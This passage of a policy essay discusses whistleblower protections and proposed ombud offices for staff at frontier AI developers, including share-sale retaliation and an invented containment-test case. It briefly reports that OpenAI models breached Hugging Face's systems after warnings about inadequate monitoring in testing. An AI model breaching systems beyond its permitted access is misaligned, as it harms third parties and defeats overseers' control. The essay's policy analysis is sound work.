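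Under these rules, a company cannot leave a report unanswered for months, which was a problem with Boeing's Speak Up channel. But the exclusion covers only officers and directors, so the law still lets a company give a report to the research manager criticized in it, which was another problem with Boeing's channel. SB 53 also does not require an outside investigator, or require companies to publish how many reports they receive and how many they uphold.

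Outsiders know little about how companies run these channels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared seven developers in the summer of 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it after the dispute over its exit agreements and also runs an anonymous hotline. In the October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, with a route to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

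Reporting to the board is valuable because it does not depend on the executive under suspicion. But a concern can be serious without breaching the company's policy, and the company can rewrite that policy. Neither company appears to publish how often staff use its channel or what happens to their reports.

Ganz and Koch's guide recommends that the board, not executives or the legal department, govern the internal channel, and that staff be able to reach the board directly through it. This would be an improvement, though directors also have an interest in the next product launch. It would not provide the independent organization that the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

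### Advice from outside the company

The AI Whistleblower Initiative comes closest to an ombudsman's advisory role. It connects insiders with specialized lawyers, who often work for free, and offers grants towards the cost of defending whistleblowers. It also campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

The Initiative's Third Opinion service is for people who are unsure whether they have anything to report. An engineer who suspects that a containment test is unsound can anonymously put a question to independent experts, whom the engineer and the Initiative choose together, without revealing confidential information. The answer might show that the concern is mistaken, or give the engineer the reasonable grounds that the law requires. However, an expert who cannot see the test results may only be able to say that the concern is plausible.

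Psst, another non-profit, lets workers deposit information in an encrypted digital safe and can connect people who have raised similar concerns. This can help when several employees have each seen only part of a problem, and it reduces the chance that one person has to come forward alone.

Neither group can demand documents from a company, question its managers or stop a dismissal, and the company has no duty to answer their letters. Both are openly on the worker's side, like the Dutch Authority's advisers and unlike organizational ombudsmen. They are also independent of the company's budget, whereas BP paid for its ombudsman. Workers should still ask who will see what they submit and whether a lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers it, because a technical expert at a charity cannot normally offer the same legal privilege as a lawyer.

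The US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds can help AI staff indirectly, because a member of Congress who hears from an AI engineer can ask it how to protect the engineer's identity. Ganz and Koch's guide is based partly on the office's standards for good whistleblower laws and on those of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group.

The guide's standards cover the offices that receive reports as well as employers. These offices should have technical expertise in AI, acknowledge a report by a fixed deadline, tell the worker what they have done, and publish anonymized figures on cases, outcomes and delays. California's attorney general will have to publish some of this information in a yearly report from 2027, but SB 53 does not require the report to include how long cases took or whether the people who reported kept their jobs.

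## Designing an ombud office for frontier AI

Several researchers have proposed offices that would give AI staff some of what an ombudsman provides, but nobody has built a complete ombud office. The proposals range from a telephone line for advice to an agency that investigates companies and pays people who report them.

### The proposals

The simplest design is an AI safety hotline, proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, where engineers could discuss concerns with ombudspersons outside their company. The nearest working service is Third Opinion, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative, then called OAISIS, launched in December 2024 (OAISIS, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). Like Third Opinion, a hotline could not protect anyone's job.

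Two earlier ideas would use bodies that a company might want anyway. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that staff take concerns to internal audit, a team that checks how well a company manages risk. The team reports to the board of directors and is independent of senior management. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer for objecting to a release, the auditors could take the matter to the board and advise the engineer on how to protect themselves. Schuett acknowledges that auditors don't typically do this.

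Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), give a similar role to a board of outside or in-house advisers. They call the role promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". Staff would have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member would need experience with whistleblowers.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a much larger body, a single office for the whole AI industry. It would receive tips about wrongdoing, investigate them, and reward and protect the people who sent them. The main model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people 10–30% of the penalty their tip leads to. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large, because an engineer may be giving up a lucrative career.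 People could report anonymously through a lawyer or a website. The office could also include an advice body to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to report.

The rewards would make this office very different from a neutral ombudsman. Only people whose reports end in a penalty would receive them, so an engineer who warned of a danger that broke no law would get nothing. Beri and Baker want the law to ban retaliation, but they do not say whether the office could reinstate a worker.

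### What 30 famous cases show

Beri and Baker studied what brings whistleblowers forward, using 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Each typically took 90 minutes to three hours to research.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
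| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Reported first to someone inside the organization | 50% |
| Reported first to someone outside | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Seventeen people clearly suffered retaliation, and another three may have.

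These figures do not measure the risk to an ordinary worker, because all 30 people succeeded in getting their information out and then became well known. A list of notable whistleblowers is more likely to include a technician who was fired, sued and gave interviews than one whose manager thanked them and fixed the fault.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 workers report problems and employers retaliate against 100 of them. If 12% of the retaliation cases become famous but only 1% of the others do, the famous cases will include 12 with retaliation and nine without. Retaliation would then appear in 57% of famous cases, compared with 10% of all cases. Famous cases could also understate retaliation, since an employer that silences someone early may keep the case out of the news.

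The even split between internal and external first reports probably has a similar bias, because problems that companies solve internally seldom become famous. The later move towards outsiders is more convincing because, as Beri and Baker note, it matches a study of British whistleblowers that did not rely on well-known cases. An AI office should therefore expect many people to arrive after their company has failed to act, when their managers already know who raised the concern.

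The sample also lacks a comparison group of people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Beri and Baker gathered some information about silent colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish. Their recommendations on rewards, anonymity and staffing rest partly on economic research and the SEC's experience. The 30 cases alone cannot show that any of these features would produce more reports.

### Three places to put the office

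An "industry-wide" office covers every company in the industry but need not belong to the industry. The office Beri and Baker propose would most naturally sit in government, since it would pay rewards from legal penalties. The table compares what an office in each location could offer if its designers chose the stronger rules available.

| | Inside a company | Shared by the industry | In government |
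|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Company budget, set by the board | Companies' fees, paid into a trust | Public money or a levy on developers |
| Appointment | Board of directors | A founding committee, then the office's own members | The legislature, or the executive with its consent |
| Removal | The board, under rules it can change | A large majority, for misconduct only | Legal grounds, where the constitution permits them |
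| Access to evidence | Direct, if managers cooperate | Whatever the contract allows | Records and witnesses, by legal order |
| Power over retaliation | Recommends that the board reverse it | Binding if the contract makes it so | Temporary and final orders, if the law grants them |
| Strongest argument for | It can see secret material early and reach the board quickly | No single company controls its budget | It can act against an unwilling employer |
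| Strongest argument against | The company can weaken or close it | Companies can refuse to join | Politicians can weaken it or leave it vacant |

An internal office could be the fastest of the three, because a board can overrule a manager the same day. According to a letter by 20 House Democrats, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before its models breached Hugging Face's systems. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026) reported the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. An auditor with direct access to the board could have taken the warning past those executives, although the board might have agreed with them. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally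 independent.

An office shared by several developers could borrow from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The board is not fully separate from Meta, because Meta appointed the trustees. If several developers paid into one trust, though, none of them could cut the budget alone. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of the substance of their decisions.

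They also expect few companies to accept such an arrangement because it would be independent. Members of a body without binding powers may have little recourse except to resign. Nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones without consulting them.

For the government option, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* shows how a report could lead to action. The advocacy group's plan would protect people who disclose violations, and a disclosure could prompt government examiners to inspect the developer outside the normal schedule. Developers would pay private examiners through a fund run by the regulator, and the law would restrict examiners from taking jobs at the companies they examine. ARI does not propose an ombudsman, but an ombud office could use both the funding arrangement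 and the job restrictions.

A federal ombudsman might lose the post after an unwelcome finding, because a US president can now probably dismiss the heads of many agencies at will. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. An engineer might hesitate to give that administration a damaging report that it could use against a company it disliked. A state office, or one whose head the legislature appoints, would avoid some of these dangers.

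Interim relief is the hardest power to obtain by agreement, because the companies most likely to retaliate are the least likely to sign a contract that lets an outsider stop them. This is a reason for government to issue the orders about retaliation. A separate charity or a shared office could provide confidential advice, which doesn't require the power to issue orders.

### What is different about AI companies

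*Equity.* Staff at many leading developers can sell their shares only in company-organized sales, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. A company can therefore punish an engineer without cutting their salary, by excluding them from a sale or cancelling shares that have not yet vested (become theirs to keep). Courts have sometimes treated such losses as speculative. According to Gitau and colleagues, the court in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* held that stock options are not wages. An office's founding law should list excluding staff from share sales, cancelling grants and clawing back vested shares as forms of retaliation.

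An engineer on an employer-sponsored visa, such as the H-1B, may lose the right to stay in the United States along with the job. Gitau and colleagues would treat a company's withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation if it was a response to a protected report. Before the case was decided, a worker who made a credible showing of this would receive permission to work and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. An ombud office could supply evidence of the dates of the report and the withdrawal. It could not grant immigration status, but if it had the power to keep the engineer employed, it could often prevent the loss of status.

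A developer can punish outside testers by closing their accounts. An ombud office could address this if its governing law protected outside testers, as Gitau and colleagues propose, and let the office order developers to restore access. Informal promises are a weak substitute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

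Employees who work with outsiders face a related risk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Balesni says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) present the firings as evidence against self-regulation, but they work on the side of whistleblowers and did not have OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with an outside researcher. They may have been breaking the rules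 or just being cautious. An ombudsman with access to both sides' records could have examined which explanation was right without publishing any secrets.

*Trade secrets and dangerous information.* Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who described a secret testing method to a government ombudsman could qualify, but one who described it to an industry body might not, unless they spoke to its lawyer. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that this immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law. LawAI also warns that overly broad protection could let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, or help criminals reproduce a dangerous capability. An office can reduce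 these risks by reading evidence on the developer's own computers and never copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

*Lawful dangers.* LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model can greatly help someone make a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, an office limited to violations would have to turn away an engineer who reported it. A mandate covering substantial and specific dangers would let the office take the report, but it still could not fine a company for lawful conduct, so it would need someone with power to act on the hazard. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could order an immediate halt if there was evidence of imminent severe harm, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

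### An invented case

In this invented case, an engineer discovers that her team skipped a containment test that the company's published safety framework requires before staff can use a new model. She reports this to her manager on March 1, 2027. On March 15 the company moves her to another team at the same salary and cancels a project grant of 1,200 unvested shares. On March 22 it excludes her from a share sale that closes on April 16. She had planned to sell 2,500 vested shares at $200 each.

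She calls a government ombud office, also invented, on March 24. A confidential adviser explains that she has 90 days from the transfer, until June 13, to file a retaliation complaint. She files the same day. Investigators, who cannot see the adviser's notes, open the case. The office sends her safety report to the AI regulator within 24 hours because colleagues may already be using the model.

On March 25 the office orders the company to preserve its test logs, the team's messages and the list of people eligible for the share sale. The company must switch off automatic deletion, and the engineer must keep her own messages. An examiner reads the logs at the company.

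The company has until April 1 to explain why the office should not grant interim relief. Its lawyers say it had planned the transfer in February and that people who change teams cannot join the sale, but they produce no document from February. The office's law presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, a rule that Ganz and Koch recommend. The company moved the engineer after 14 days and excluded her from the sale after 21.

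On April 9 the office orders the company to include her shares in the sale and hold the $500,000 in a protected account. If her complaint fails, she will get the shares back and the buyer will get the money. She stays on the new team for now, since a final order can reverse the transfer.

The office has three months to reach a finding. On June 24 it concludes that her report contributed to both actions. Four other people changed teams that spring, and the company let all of them sell shares. Her manager had also complained in a message that her report would delay the launch. The company cannot show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. The office releases the money, returns her to the project, restores the grant and awards legal costs. The company has 30 days to appeal, but must obey the order in the meantime. The regulator separately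 requires the company to run the missing test.

| Deadline | Advisory office | Office with binding powers |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Asks the company to keep the records | Orders it to keep them |
| March 31 | Acknowledges her complaint and explains her options | Acknowledges it and confirms the investigation |
| April 9 | Suggests that the company let her sell | Orders the sale and protects the money |
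| June 24 | Can offer more advice or mediation | Issues a finding and a remedy |
| July 24 | Helps her find a lawyer | Enforces the order unless a court suspends it |

If the company rejects the suggestion on April 9, the advisory office can do little before the sale closes a week later. Suppose the engineer then sues and wins in April 2028, when the shares are worth $140. By then, 300 shares from the cancelled grant would have vested. The calculation uses 6% simple interest and ignores tax.

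| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money she would have received in the sale | 2,500 × $200 | $500,000 |
| One year's interest | $500,000 × 6% | $30,000 |
| Less the shares she still owns | 2,500 × $140 | −$350,000 |
| **Loss from missing the sale** | | **$180,000** |
| Shares that would have vested | 300 × $140 | $42,000 |
| **Total lost equity** | | **$222,000** |

The company should also restore the other 900 shares in the grant. Her salary never fell, so if back pay means only cash wages, she would get none, even under a law that doubles it. She would have to claim the $222,000 as other damages. If the share price had risen to $260, the company could argue that missing the sale had made her richer, even if she had needed the money to pay her lawyer. The interim order avoids this dispute because it preserves the sale.

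### Objections

A new ombud office could duplicate existing work. The Labor Department already handles many retaliation claims and regulators already examine safety, so another office could waste money and leave workers unsure where to go. But most frontier developers are private, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that private-sector staff generally have weaker protection than public employees. The office in the invented case leaves the technical decision to the regulator and deals with the worker's job. If Congress gave the Labor Department strong powers over AI cases, a small advice service might be all that was still needed.

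In *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), LawAI argues that a designated office or hotline could also improve how reported information is handled, which it suggests may matter even more than protection from retaliation. Companies would have some reason to support an official channel too, since it could keep their secrets more securely than many separate inboxes.

An ombud office with a reassuring name may encourage people to take risks it cannot protect them from. This is a serious objection to a hotline or an internal contact point, and Canada's experience shows that an office created by law can disappoint people too. Advisers should tell callers at the start what the office cannot do and when their legal deadlines are. The office should also publish how many people kept or regained their jobs and equity, so that later callers can judge the risk.

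The office would need technical expertise, because an investigator who cannot read a test log has to rely on the company's explanation of it. Schuett finds few candidates who know both AI and auditing, and a government office would have to compete with AI companies' pay. ARI suggests employing government examiners under a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules. The office could also keep a list of outside specialists and check them for conflicts of interest in each case.

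The ombud office would need enough staff as well as the right staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and a 2023 estimate put the team that sorts them at 30 to 50 people, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person per year. An office for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to watch, but one report about a model's behavior could take weeks to investigate.

At least ten of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers had a grudge, yet their information exposed wrongdoing, so a bad motive does not make a report false. The sample cannot show how often grudges produce false reports, because people whose accusations failed were unlikely to appear on the lists. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance if they rarely succeed, but this underestimates the burden on a small company that has to answer them. An interim order can also burden an employer before anyone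 knows whether the complaint is true. The office should require some evidence before issuing an order, give every order an end date and let the employer challenge it quickly. Holding the sale money in a protected account, as in the invented case, also limits the damage if the office's first decision is wrong.

An office that collected evidence from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. One leak could expose several companies' secrets and the names of everyone who had complained. Inspecting files at the company reduces the risk to secrets, but managers may work out who complained from the files an examiner asks to see. To make this harder, examiners can request more records than they need or include the disputed test in a routine inspection. Neither method will hide the identity of an engineer who was the only person to object to a skipped test, and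 the adviser should tell her so before she files.
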